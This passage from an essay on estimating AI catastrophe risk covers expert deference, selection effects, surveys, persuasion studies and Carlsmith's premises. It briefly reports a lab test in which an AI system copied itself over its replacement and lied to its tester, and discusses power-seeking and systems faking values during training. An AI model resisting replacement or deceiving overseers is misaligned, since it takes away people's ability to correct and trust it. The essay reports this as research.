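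A few famous cases can't establish the probability, because they are as easy to cherry-pick as failed prophecies. To estimate it, the engineer would need a list of real risks that were once unfamiliar, with a record of how people first received each one. The number of ignored cranks doesn't affect this estimate, although it does affect how likely a new warning is to be true before considering how people react to it.

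The cases suggest that the kind of dismissal matters. The astronomers and the collider physicists had specific reasons that other people could check and that would have held whoever raised the alarm. The companies selling leaded petrol had a large financial interest, and treated the absence of proven harm as evidence of safety. Rutherford was sincere and expert, but he was judging by the methods known in 1933. Physicists changed their minds quickly after the discovery of nuclear fission in late 1938. People could easily respond to a real danger with indifference, self-interest or a judgement based on current technology, so a probability of 0.5 or more seems fair for those responses. They would much less often respond with a specific refutation that held up when other experts examined it, and for that response even 0.1 may be too high.

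Most of the world's disregard for AI risk is of the first sort. Sceptics offer specific reasons, but none has persuaded informed opponents the way the cosmic-ray argument persuaded physicists. The engineer's credence should therefore fall to nearer 12 per cent than 3. A sceptic who thinks such a refutation already exists should choose a lower figure, but others can ask to see the refutation.

### Whose disbelief counts?

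Whose opinions you count can matter more than how you combine them. Lewis gives the example of someone in the early 1940s asking whether explosives could become thousands of times more powerful. Experts on explosives would have said no, and the physicists working on the atomic bomb would have said yes. This person could resolve to "trust the experts" and still not know which group to ask.

Several groups have a claim to expertise on AI catastrophe, and none of them covers the whole question.

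| Group | What its members know best | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | How current systems work and what limits them | Many have careers or money invested in AI, and few study its effects on society |
| AI safety researchers | How training can go wrong and how systems might evade control | Most chose the work because they were already worried |
| Forecasters | Turning mixed evidence into calibrated probabilities | Their proven skill is on short-range questions |
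| Economists and historians of technology | How inventions spread and how competition and regulation shape them | Past inventions did not pursue aims of their own |

The choice affects the answer a great deal. The median machine-learning researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 5 per cent on the broadest version of the question. Suppose safety researchers put it at 30 per cent. If the engineer gives the first group 90 per cent of the weight, she gets 7.5 per cent, and if she weights the groups equally, she gets 17.5 per cent. She can't find the right weights by deferring to experts, because she would first have to decide which experts to ask. Lewis admits that picking experts, and correcting for their biases and shared sources, starts to look like an inside view.

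Some of the disagreement is about how small a risk must be before it can be ignored. One commenter on Lewis's essay thought that AI researchers and effective altruists gave fairly similar odds, but that the researchers were more willing to ignore a danger with less than a 10 per cent chance. Knowing about neural networks doesn't make someone an authority on how much attention a 5 per cent chance of extinction deserves.

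In *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, Englander describes trying to apply modesty to this subject while doing doctoral research on how likely such risks are. He distrusted his own impression because people at least as clever as he was had studied the subject for longer and disagreed with him, and because his opinion kept changing with whatever he had read last. Anyone can check whether the second reason applies to them. If the engineer would have said 20 per cent after the book and 3 per cent after a good rebuttal, her 20 per cent partly reflects the order in which she read them.

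Englander put the chance of human-level AI in the next 10 to 40 years between 5 and 95 per cent, and the chance of a catastrophic outcome if it came between 0.1 and 95 per cent. Multiplying the two low ends gives a 0.005 per cent chance of catastrophe, and multiplying the two high ends gives about 90 per cent. Deferring to experts who disagree this much rules out almost no estimate of the risk.

He had trouble deciding whom to defer to. Safety researchers had chosen the field because they were already worried about the problem, and working on it might have biased them further. Other AI researchers often hadn't considered the arguments they were attacking. He considered listening only to experts who had clearly thought about the case against their own position, or breaking the question into parts.

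His list of things that would change his mind is more useful than his ranges. He would give weight to a person with relevant expertise who had clearly thought about the other side's arguments, especially one who disagreed with close colleagues. Another member of Yudkowsky's own institute agreeing with Yudkowsky would hardly change his mind, because their errors are likely to be correlated. A direct argument about AI would have to come with an explanation of why the experts on the other side hadn't properly considered it. This is a stricter form of Lewis's test. A newcomer with a correct new objection would struggle to pass it, and if everyone adopted it, good arguments would spread slowly.

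Englander found sceptics' concessions the most helpful evidence. He thought many sceptics granted much of what the worried side claimed, which was a large part of why his upper limits were so high. A concession is informative because loyalty to one's own side can't explain it. Hanson's agreement that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century is stronger evidence than the same statement from Yudkowsky. But a sceptic who grants that powerful AI is coming hasn't granted that it will escape control, and anyone inferring what sceptics leave unsaid can find what they hope to find. Englander acknowledged that he might have misread some of them.

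Concessions also suggest which experts to trust on each part of a question. Lewis mentions the astronomers who once thought space travel impossible. They agreed with early rocket scientists about how fast a craft would have to go, but disagreed about whether any engine could get it there, and astronomers had no special knowledge of engines. Someone who deferred to astronomers on the required speed and to rocket scientists on the engine would have reached the right answer.

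The engineer can treat the AI argument the same way, by laying out its steps herself and asking who knows most about each. Machine-learning researchers are the best guides to what training can and can't control, although they disagree among themselves. Economists and historians know more about whether companies in a race hold back a profitable but possibly dangerous product. A civil engineer has her own experience of whether organisations keep to their safety margins when a deadline is close and a rival is ahead, and may know more about this than many of the people she was planning to defer to.

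## Does it matter that many sceptics have not studied the arguments?

While the engineer works out whom to trust on each step, people who worry about AI may offer her a short cut. They say most sceptics haven't engaged with the arguments, and that if she listens only to people who have read the books and papers, she will find that most of them are worried.

The doubts of someone who has never considered whether AI safety deserves serious attention are weak evidence that it doesn't. But agreement among well-read people is also limited evidence that it does, because they were not chosen at random to read about AI. They kept reading because they found the subject worth their time.

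### Why the people who know most may agree anyway

*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025), a post on LessWrong, quotes an objection from the economist Philip Trammell. He describes how people respond to an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of charitable money, or that Sikhism is true. They hear a first round of arguments, and how convincing these seem depends partly on their real strength and partly on chance. People who find them too weak lose interest. The others raise their remaining objections, hear a second round in reply, and decide again whether to go on.

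Suppose 1,000 people start, there are five rounds, and each round persuades 60 per cent of those who hear it.

| Round | People who hear it | Persuaded | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| 2 | 600 | 360 | 240 |
| 3 | 360 | 216 | 144 |
| 4 | 216 | 130 | 86 |
| 5 | 130 | 78 | 52 |

The 78 believers are 60 per cent of the 130 people who heard the whole case, so they can truthfully say that most people who know it accept it. They can also say that each of the 922 doubters rejected a step that most people who heard it accepted. Yet if randomly chosen people had to hear all five rounds, only about 8 per cent would accept every step (0.6⁵ = 0.078). These numbers would be the same whether the claim was true or false, provided each round persuaded the same share of listeners.

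This calculation assumes that everyone is equally easy to persuade. Suppose instead that half of the 1,000 people have a 90 per cent chance of accepting the argument in each round, and the other half have a 30 per cent chance. The first round still persuades 600 people. But by the fifth and last round, almost everyone left is from the more receptive half, and 89 per cent of those remaining accept the last step. An outsider would see nearly all the well-informed people agree, although 70 per cent of the original audience had rejected the case.

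The engineer finished the book, so she has passed through the same filter, as have most people she would meet at a talk on the subject. She therefore learns little from the fact that well-read people agree, and has to look at the arguments themselves or find people who heard them for some reason other than sympathy. The filter doesn't make the claim false, since many people would also drop out over five rounds of quantum mechanics.

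Noosphere89 added that in some fields a few people are far ahead of everyone else. A small group with a strange belief may therefore be the few who understand the subject or the few misled by the filter, and outsiders struggle to tell which. A commenter called 1a3orn compared some belief systems to an advance-fee fraud, in which an implausible opening message drives away everyone except the people likely to pay. Weak early claims or an abrasive leader can similarly drive away the people who would have refuted the later claims. 1a3orn didn't think this required dishonesty, because belief systems with this structure would tend to survive whatever their members intended.

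### Are poor rebuttals evidence?

Raemon, another commenter, at first held back from fully accepting the case for AI risk because it was complicated and he could imagine clever people talking him into it even if it was wrong. Over four years he read the critics, including Hanson, and kept finding that they didn't seem to understand or address the main points, so he took their opinions less seriously. He has since found some critics who deal with most of the real points. They haven't convinced him that the danger is small, but some have offered ways of seeing the problem that might change what people should do about it.

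Noosphere89 agreed that bad rebuttals are some evidence for the claim, but thought the evidence was limited because the filter is hard to remove. People who leave after the first round mostly write nothing, or quickly dismiss the little they heard, so poor rebuttals would be common even if the claim were false. Suppose a typical rebuttal has a 90 per cent chance of being poor if the danger is real and a 70 per cent chance if it isn't. Reading one poor rebuttal should then raise the engineer's credence from 20 per cent to about 24. Ten rebuttals that repeat the same mistake provide little more evidence than one. Raemon also judged for himself which points were the main ones, and a critic might have disagreed.

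The forecaster Nuño Sempere made a broader complaint in a 2023 essay on why very high estimates of AI risk made him uneasy. He took the danger seriously, putting it at around 10 per cent, but he thought that a small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments for concern while no community had spent the same effort looking for arguments against it. Someone whose first reaction is that the chance is one in a million moves on to something else rather than becoming a full-time critic of AI risk.

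One of Sempere's fellow forecasters compared this with Christian apologetics. Far more people work full time defending Christianity than attacking it, so the defenders have an answer to every common objection and feel that they are winning. The forecaster conceded that defenders of evolution, who are right, are in much the same position when they argue with creationists. Sempere also noticed that enthusiasts tend to answer each newcomer's objection separately. A believer can win every one of these conversations without having to weigh all the objections together.

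A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, replied that every widespread claim has passed through some selection, and that this usually means only a little extra searching for the reader. He argued that people had debated AI risk for decades, so even if one side had worked ten times as hard, the thousandth argument would matter far less than the tenth. He also said that machine-learning researchers greatly outnumber safety researchers and have their own reasons to look for reassuring arguments. Sempere answered that MIRI paid people to communicate its views, while no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paid anyone to say MIRI was wrong.

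Some dissent is paid for. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lists gaps in the standard argument, although it comes from a group that studies AI risk. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of safety work, ran an essay contest on its views about AI with first prizes of $50,000. It gave a further $75,000 to a forecasting study that it considered the best recent challenge to those views. These efforts make the search for objections less one-sided than Sempere suggested, but they mostly attract people who already find the subject interesting and still miss those who left after the first round.

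### Rules of thumb for ignoring a claim

Many people reject AI risk after reading only a headline. In 2019 the AI researcher David Krueger listed eight rules of thumb that would lead a sensible person to do this. He thought that many machine-learning researchers had never seriously considered the danger, and that in a way they might be right not to, because even deciding whether an idea is worth studying takes time. The case for AI risk failed so many useful tests that, at first glance, its supporters looked like people who think the Earth is flat.

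| Rule of thumb | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Only outsiders are worried, not experts | Overtaken |
| Warnings about new technology have a poor record | Still applies |
| Nobody can say how it would actually happen | Partly overtaken, since researchers have published detailed scenarios |
| It comes from science fiction | Weak, since many real technologies appeared in fiction first |
| Nobody can test it | Partly overtaken |
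| It is too extreme | Still applies |
| The AI systems I work with are stupid | Overtaken |
| It is too far off to plan for | Largely overtaken |

Yoshua Bengio's change of mind shows how quickly some of these reasons stopped holding. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls that the systems in his laboratory used to be so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened. He expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries. By 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, he expected it within 5 to 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. In 2025 AI systems showed that they could win the International Mathematical Olympiad. Kestin and Soares (2026) write in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that this came more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted.

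One of Krueger's readers identified two separate worries in the complaint that nobody can test the claim. The first is that researchers do better work when they can quickly find out whether they are wrong, and this had kept the reader away from AI safety for years. The second is that people should believe only what somebody has already verified, a rule that doesn't help when they must act on a warning before the outcome is known. Experiments have eased the first worry. Bengio's *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* describes a test in which an AI system found in its files that a new version would replace it. It copied itself over the new version and gave a false answer when the human tester asked what had happened. Tests like this can show whether systems deceive people in a laboratory, but not whether deception will end in catastrophe.

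Some people who know the arguments well still give weight to these rules. A safety researcher who edited a newsletter on the field said that six of the eight made him distinctly more sceptical, all except those about outsiders and science fiction. Of those six, only the poor record of earlier warnings and the general suspicion of extreme claims still apply in full. Another senior safety researcher complained that Krueger had written some of the rules as straw men, since Krueger knew perfectly well that experts were worried. Krueger did this on purpose, to show how the case looks to someone who has barely heard of it. But a list of weak objections can lead believers to think there are no stronger ones.

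Nobody can study every alarming claim. If a physicist receives 50 home-made theories of the universe each year and each takes 20 hours to check, checking them all would take more than half her working time, so she has to reject most of them on appearance. Krueger thought researchers shouldn't refuse to consider AI risk when someone they respect presents the case well. He was less sure that they owe it any attention if they have seen only a few headlines about Elon Musk.

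How credible people appear matters less once a listener has examined their arguments. MIRI made this point in reply to the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, who had listed 22 objections to the case for AI safety, half of them from the outside view. If two people look like cranks but only one gives good reasons, a listener who has heard those reasons no longer needs to give much weight to how either looked.

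Refusing to study the arguments can therefore be a sensible way to save time, but it doesn't produce an informed opinion. The physicist may throw the letters away, but she can't then tell the engineer that she examined the theories and found them wrong. Reasons for refusing can also go out of date. Someone who dismissed AI risk in 2019 because the systems in their laboratory were hopeless needs a new reason. AI developers and legislators voting on AI bills have the weakest excuse for not looking, because examining the danger is part of their work.

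### What AI experts know about the case

Researchers can check whether sceptical experts know the arguments. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Most of the 1,090 people Field emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about one in ten replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers.

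Field asked how well they knew ideas from AI safety and ordinary machine learning. "Scalable oversight" means ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. "Instrumental convergence" is the tendency of systems with different goals to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. This tendency is a central step in the argument the engineer read.

| Concept | Experts who had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
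|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Logistic regression (ordinary machine learning) | 2% |
| Markov random fields (ordinary machine learning) | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation (ordinary machine learning) | 43% |

In the survey, 21 per cent knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well and at least 37 per cent had heard of it, although the abstract wrongly says that only 21 per cent had heard of it. People who don't know the term may still accept the idea, since 51 per cent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Many experts were also just as unfamiliar with some terms from their own field.

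The answers fell into two loose clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a misbehaving system, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. People in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control, and knew more safety terms. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

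Across both clusters, 78 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77 per cent in the body of the paper). This result is less dramatic than it sounds, because 43 per cent said on another question that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. At least about a fifth of the experts must therefore have agreed with both statements. "Catastrophic" can also cover misuse and accidents that fall far short of extinction. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reported a figure of 3 per cent for existential risk in its survey of researchers, although a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future systems.

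Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The data are consistent with this but support it only weakly. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at only −0.23 with the belief that people overstate the risks, which, when squared, means it accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the answers. Safety researchers know the term from their work and are also the most worried, so their answers may account for part of even this weak correlation. Trammell's filter would also produce such a correlation, because people who find the danger implausible have no reason to learn the vocabulary. The sample was also small, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

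### What happens when people hear the arguments?

An experiment can avoid self-selection by choosing who reads the arguments. Field's survey included one, which randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings. Three warned about advanced technology, including a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Participants seemed slightly more concerned afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and people who read very different texts responded in much the same way. However, they read for only five minutes, which is a weak test of a book-length argument.

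AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, read one argument, and then estimated it again. In the main round, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent did not change it, and the average rose by about 1.3 per cent. In an earlier round, when the pollsters printed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them.

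The pollsters also included a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. The argument that experts are worried did worst at raising estimates. One reader suggested this was because it mentioned a 5 per cent chance of extinction, when many participants had started with a higher figure. Participants' median estimate before they read any arguments was 11 per cent. If a sentence about music does about as well as a real argument, small movements in such a poll are very weak evidence of how good the arguments are.

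A longer encounter with the arguments had a larger effect. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin then put objections to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people there, 89 answered the same survey before and after. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent. The mean rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, because 61 per cent of respondents didn't change their answer.

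| How much people had heard before | Number of people | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, perhaps because they were hearing the case for the first time or had not yet heard the best replies to it. The fall among experts amounts to two people. Before the event, people who knew the subject well gave much the same estimates as people who didn't, which counts somewhat against the idea that knowledge produces concern. But everyone there had chosen to attend a talk on human extinction, and Kestin and Soares wrote up the results themselves. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them had lost interest, the published figures leave out the people Trammell's argument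 is about.

Vael Gates came closer to the random sample that Trammell imagined. In early 2022 Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences, according to *Interviews*, the project's website. Gates asked whether highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and whether they would have an incentive to avoid being shut off. The researchers were fairly evenly split on both questions. If half accept each claim, and accepting one doesn't make a person more likely to accept the other, only a quarter will accept both. Five or six months later, 51 per cent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. However, researchers could decline to take part, and a friendly conversation with an interviewer who is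 worried about AI may persuade people for reasons unrelated to the argument.

How researchers ask about a change in views also matters. In a pilot study, the campaigner Noah Wilson found that 79 per cent of people reported more concern about catastrophic risks after about three minutes with educational material. People who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher wants. AI Impacts instead asked for a number before and after, and found far less change.

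These studies measure how persuasive the arguments are, not whether they are sound. They do count against the idea that most sceptics would change their minds if they heard the arguments, because when researchers measured people's estimates directly, most people didn't change them.

### Motives on both sides

If the arguments alone don't explain who believes in the danger, motives may explain some of it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) suggest that the public turns away from the subject for psychological reasons, such as avoiding reminders of death, underestimating exponential growth, and finding it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. When they tested messages with 1,063 people, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. Trippenbach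 and colleagues, who want to build public pressure for regulation, also suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message. That goes well beyond their result, because people can believe a message without being moved to act on it.

People who build AI have a more personal reason to doubt the danger. In 2019 Bengio read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which sets out the argument about losing control. He understood it intellectually but continued his research and was, as he puts it, "looking the other way". Accepting the conclusion would have meant asking whether his life's work was harmful, and he thinks human nature leads people to brush such thoughts aside. His experience is evidence against the view that sceptics only need to read more.

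Bengio changed his mind partly because of the evidence of ChatGPT's abilities and partly out of love for his family. In his later talk, he says he didn't take the arguments seriously until he began to think about the future of his children and grandchild. His grandchild's future is a good reason to care about the danger, but it doesn't affect how likely that danger is. Bengio accepts that biases probably still affect his thinking, and he asks people on both sides to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

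The safety community has incentives of its own. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.) A small group of like-minded donors funds many of the programmes that train new researchers. Many people in the field work, live and socialise together in a few cities, and they often publish without formal review on LessWrong or similar sites. A researcher who concluded that the danger was negligible could lose a grant, a job and many friends.

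Such a community may also read too much into its own experiments. Transformer quotes a paper that compares research on scheming by AI systems with attempts some fifty years ago to teach language to apes, in which researchers who hoped to find language saw more of it than was there. The comparison applies to tests like the one in which a system copied itself over its replacement, since worried people designed and interpreted many of them. The paper calls for stricter experiments and doesn't deny that the risk is real.

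Salvaggio (2025), a sceptic who attends AGI conferences, describes the pressure in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*. He compares the conferences to services in somebody else's church. In policy discussions he has joined, people apologise for sounding like sceptics before they raise doubts, which seems to earn them credibility with the group. Salvaggio calls today's AI "hopelessly stupid", which fits badly with its results in mathematics. But if doubters have to apologise before they speak, some will say nothing, and others will overestimate how much everyone agrees.

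The financial incentive to play the danger down is much larger. The $205 million covers almost two years, and companies invest more than a thousand times as much in AI in a single year. Trippenbach and colleagues also describe new political funds in the United States that aim to elect legislators who will avoid regulating AI. But people mostly respond to the rewards around them, which differ from group to group. The MIRI employee who replied to Sempere guessed that a machine-learning researcher might sound crazy for putting the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent. He thought the safest course among effective altruists in 2023 was to give a medium-sized probability, high enough to be taken seriously but lower than MIRI's.

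A motive can explain why someone might be wrong without showing that they are. Since both sides have motives, the engineer can't settle the question by listing them. But, as with sceptics' concessions, she can give more weight to people who reached a conclusion they had reason not to want. Bengio gave up a comfortable view of his own career. MIRI was founded to build advanced AI as fast as possible, but within a few years Yudkowsky came to think this was dangerous. According to a MIRI employee, Peter Thiel, an early major donor, later withdrew his support because he found the institute too gloomy. A safety researcher who publishes reasons to think the danger is smaller than colleagues believe deserves the same extra weight.

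## How much weight can a detailed argument bear?

Setting motives aside, the engineer still can't find a fatal flaw in the argument. How much that should count depends on how often she would miss the flaw in a bad argument.

### Convincing arguments that were wrong

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described this problem in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who claimed that historians had misdated much of the ancient world by centuries. Velikovsky seemed obviously right, then his critics did, then the replies to the critics, and Alexander kept switching sides for several rounds. Reading other writers with eccentric theories ended this cycle. Some argued almost as well as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another, so most had to be wrong however convincing each one seemed.

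Alexander decided to stop letting clever arguments change his mind on subjects he knew little about. If false arguments convince him as often as true ones, being convinced is no evidence that an argument is true, and he should keep his original belief.

Suppose the engineer gave the book's argument a 10 per cent chance of being sound before she opened it, and suppose she would find no fatal flaw in 95 per cent of sound arguments. If she finds none in this one, how confident she should be that it is sound depends on what share of unsound arguments would also get past her.

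| Share of unsound arguments in which she would miss the flaw | Her credence that this one is sound |
|---|---|
| 95% | 10% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 10% | 51% |

She probably belongs near the bottom of the table on bridge design and near the top on neural networks. She can get some idea of her place by reading able people who disagree, as Alexander did. If she agrees with each of them in turn, as Englander did, she misses most flaws and should hardly move from 10 per cent. If she can say exactly where one of them goes wrong, and a specialist confirms it, she can trust her judgement more.

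Alexander still trusted his own reasoning on most subjects and did not recommend this helplessness for everything. He was glad that some people never learn it. They are more likely to fall for nonsense, but they also notice when something everybody accepts is wrong. Someone who does learn it has to apply it to both sides, so the engineer should be equally unmoved by an elegant essay or book whether it argues that AI is harmless or deadly.

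### Carlsmith's six premises

An argument is easier to examine when its steps are separate. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, divided the case into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. He considered AI systems that can outdo the best people at work that brings power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power would allow them to do.

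| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look worth deploying | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
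| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

His reasons show where he thought the argument was weakest. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any situation, but he thought it might be much easier to build one that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, which is all developers need. Ordinary testing would expose many faults unless a system hid them, and he considered such deception a fairly specific behaviour that might not be common. He also expected smaller accidents to give warning before a trillion-dollar one. A trillion dollars of damage is itself only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and far less severe than humans losing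 control.

Carlsmith called his estimate highly unstable. When he put in the lowest and highest figures he found plausible, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central guess moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. Other people who assigned probabilities to the same six premises for Open Philanthropy reached totals from far below 1 per cent to more than 70 per cent. Splitting up the argument showed which premises they disagreed about, but didn't bring them to agreement.

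Events have since tested the two premises about building such systems. OpenAI's Sam Altman says in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that models are "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities", and companies compete to sell systems that carry out long plans by themselves. If the engineer sets both premises to 100 per cent and keeps Carlsmith's other figures, the product rises from 5 to about 10 per cent. She might also change the other figures, because developers have had less time than he expected to learn how to control such systems but now have real ones to study.

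### What multiplying does to a guess

A product of six guesses can hide an error that all six share, even though it looks more rigorous than a single guess. Most of the people Carlsmith talks to about AI already worry about it, as he points out. If talking to them had made each of his six figures 25 per cent too high, the errors would multiply, and the correct product would be 1.3 per cent instead of 5.

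Other critics complain that long chains of steps make almost anything look unlikely. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. With a 50 per cent chance at each, Trump's overall chance came to about 2 per cent, but he won. A candidate who survives the early stages has shown that he has loyal voters and can withstand scandal, so his chances in the later ones should be much better than even.

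Yudkowsky named this the "multiple stage fallacy" and identified three causes. People don't revise their later estimates enough after assuming the earlier steps have happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. And they avoid giving any step a very high probability, so every step they add lowers the overall probability.

Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can give far too low an answer if each probability isn't revised to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose that advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that a catastrophe happens only if three safeguards all fail. Each safeguard has a 90 per cent chance of failing if control is hard and a 10 per cent chance if it is easy. Someone who considers each safeguard by itself will give it a 50 per cent chance of failing, and will multiply the three to get 12.5 per cent. The right answer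 is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, or 36.5 per cent, because the safeguards tend to fail together.

Carlsmith knew of these problems and tried restating his argument. A version with three premises gave 65% × 35% × 20%, again about 5 per cent. So did a version in which he estimated the chance of things going well at each step. This reassured him only slightly, since he already knew which answer the new versions ought to match. He also pointed out that an argument with few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that some outcomes really do require many steps. Nate Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* praised the report's reasoning and agreed that the risk was at least 5 per cent, but called that number much too low.

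The same dispute arose in January 2026 over a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The reviewer, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, listed five ways humanity might survive and estimated the chance that each would work if the earlier ones failed.

| Way of escaping | Chance that it works |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AI capable of taking over | 10% |
| Ordinary training makes such AI safe enough | 70% |
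| Researchers find better methods that do | 70% |
| A near miss leads people to shut the dangerous systems down | 60% |
| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% |

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 per cent. The blogger thought this appallingly high, well above a person's risk of dying in a car crash, but still considered himself an optimist. He knew of the multiple-stage fallacy, and replied that he had taken the earlier failures into account at each stage and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all.

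Max Harms, who does alignment research at MIRI, answered in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that saying one has allowed for the earlier stages isn't the same as doing it. If ordinary training has failed to make AI safe, the problem is harder than the blogger hoped, and better methods should look less promising too. Cutting their chance from 70 to 30 per cent would raise his total from 2.6 to about 6 per cent. Harms also listed routes to disaster that the five stages leave out. One rogue system might do terrible damage although most others behave well, or people might hand over control little by little in order to stay competitive. (The blogger had counted deliberate misuse of AI separately, at about 8 per cent.)

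The blogger had also defended his figures by taking "the outside view on each step", allowing for considerable uncertainty at every stage. Harms called this a nonsense move, and showed that it can produce an alarming answer as easily as a comforting one. Someone with no particular knowledge of the year 2093 might say that humanity has a 99 per cent chance of surviving AI in that year. If they say the same of every year for a century, they get a 63 per cent chance of extinction. Harms is right, because when someone gives a moderate answer at every step, the total depends on how many steps there are.

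That doesn't establish a high figure either. Harms shares the book's pessimism, but he said that a non-expert who finishes it equally pessimistic has probably made a mistake, because nobody should become extremely confident about a controversial subject from a single book.

The engineer can catch some of these errors by estimating the chance that humanity survives as well as the chance that it doesn't. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) reduce the argument to two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. They then sort the ways people might survive into four kinds. Technical barriers might stop progress, governments might ban it, the systems might have goals that leave people alone, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. If the engineer gives each of these a 50 per cent chance of saving humanity,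 assuming the earlier ones have failed, the risk is about 6 per cent. If she gives each only a 20 per cent chance, the risk is about 41 per cent. When her answer is far from the one she gets from Carlsmith's premises, at least one set of figures doesn't reflect what she believes.

### Where the chain may break

This arithmetic doesn't show why a step might be false. Katja Grace, who led the large survey of AI researchers, looked for reasons in 2022, and AI Impacts published her list of gaps in the argument.

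Several of them concern goals. Companies will plausibly want AI that pursues goals, but it doesn't follow that such AI will try to control everything that might help. Grace imagines a system that behaves like somebody trying to make Walmart profitable. It forecasts demand and plans strategy, but it never considers seizing the world's resources, because its makers didn't produce that kind of behaviour. Employers often prefer workers who follow the rules to workers who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways, so the market may favour such AI too. Many goals are also short-term. A player who only wants to win her current chess game has no reason to spend time gathering resources.

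Grace also doubts that slightly wrong values must be disastrous. People's values differ, and most people could live with a future shaped by someone else's. The question is therefore how close an AI's values need to be to human values, and nobody knows. Writers on AI risk have warned that leaving one thing out of a list of human values, such as the dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace answers that image generators trained on many photographs almost never leave the nose off a face, though a child drawing from memory might. She makes an important exception for a system that understands it is in training and only pretends to have the values its makers want, because its real values could be anything.

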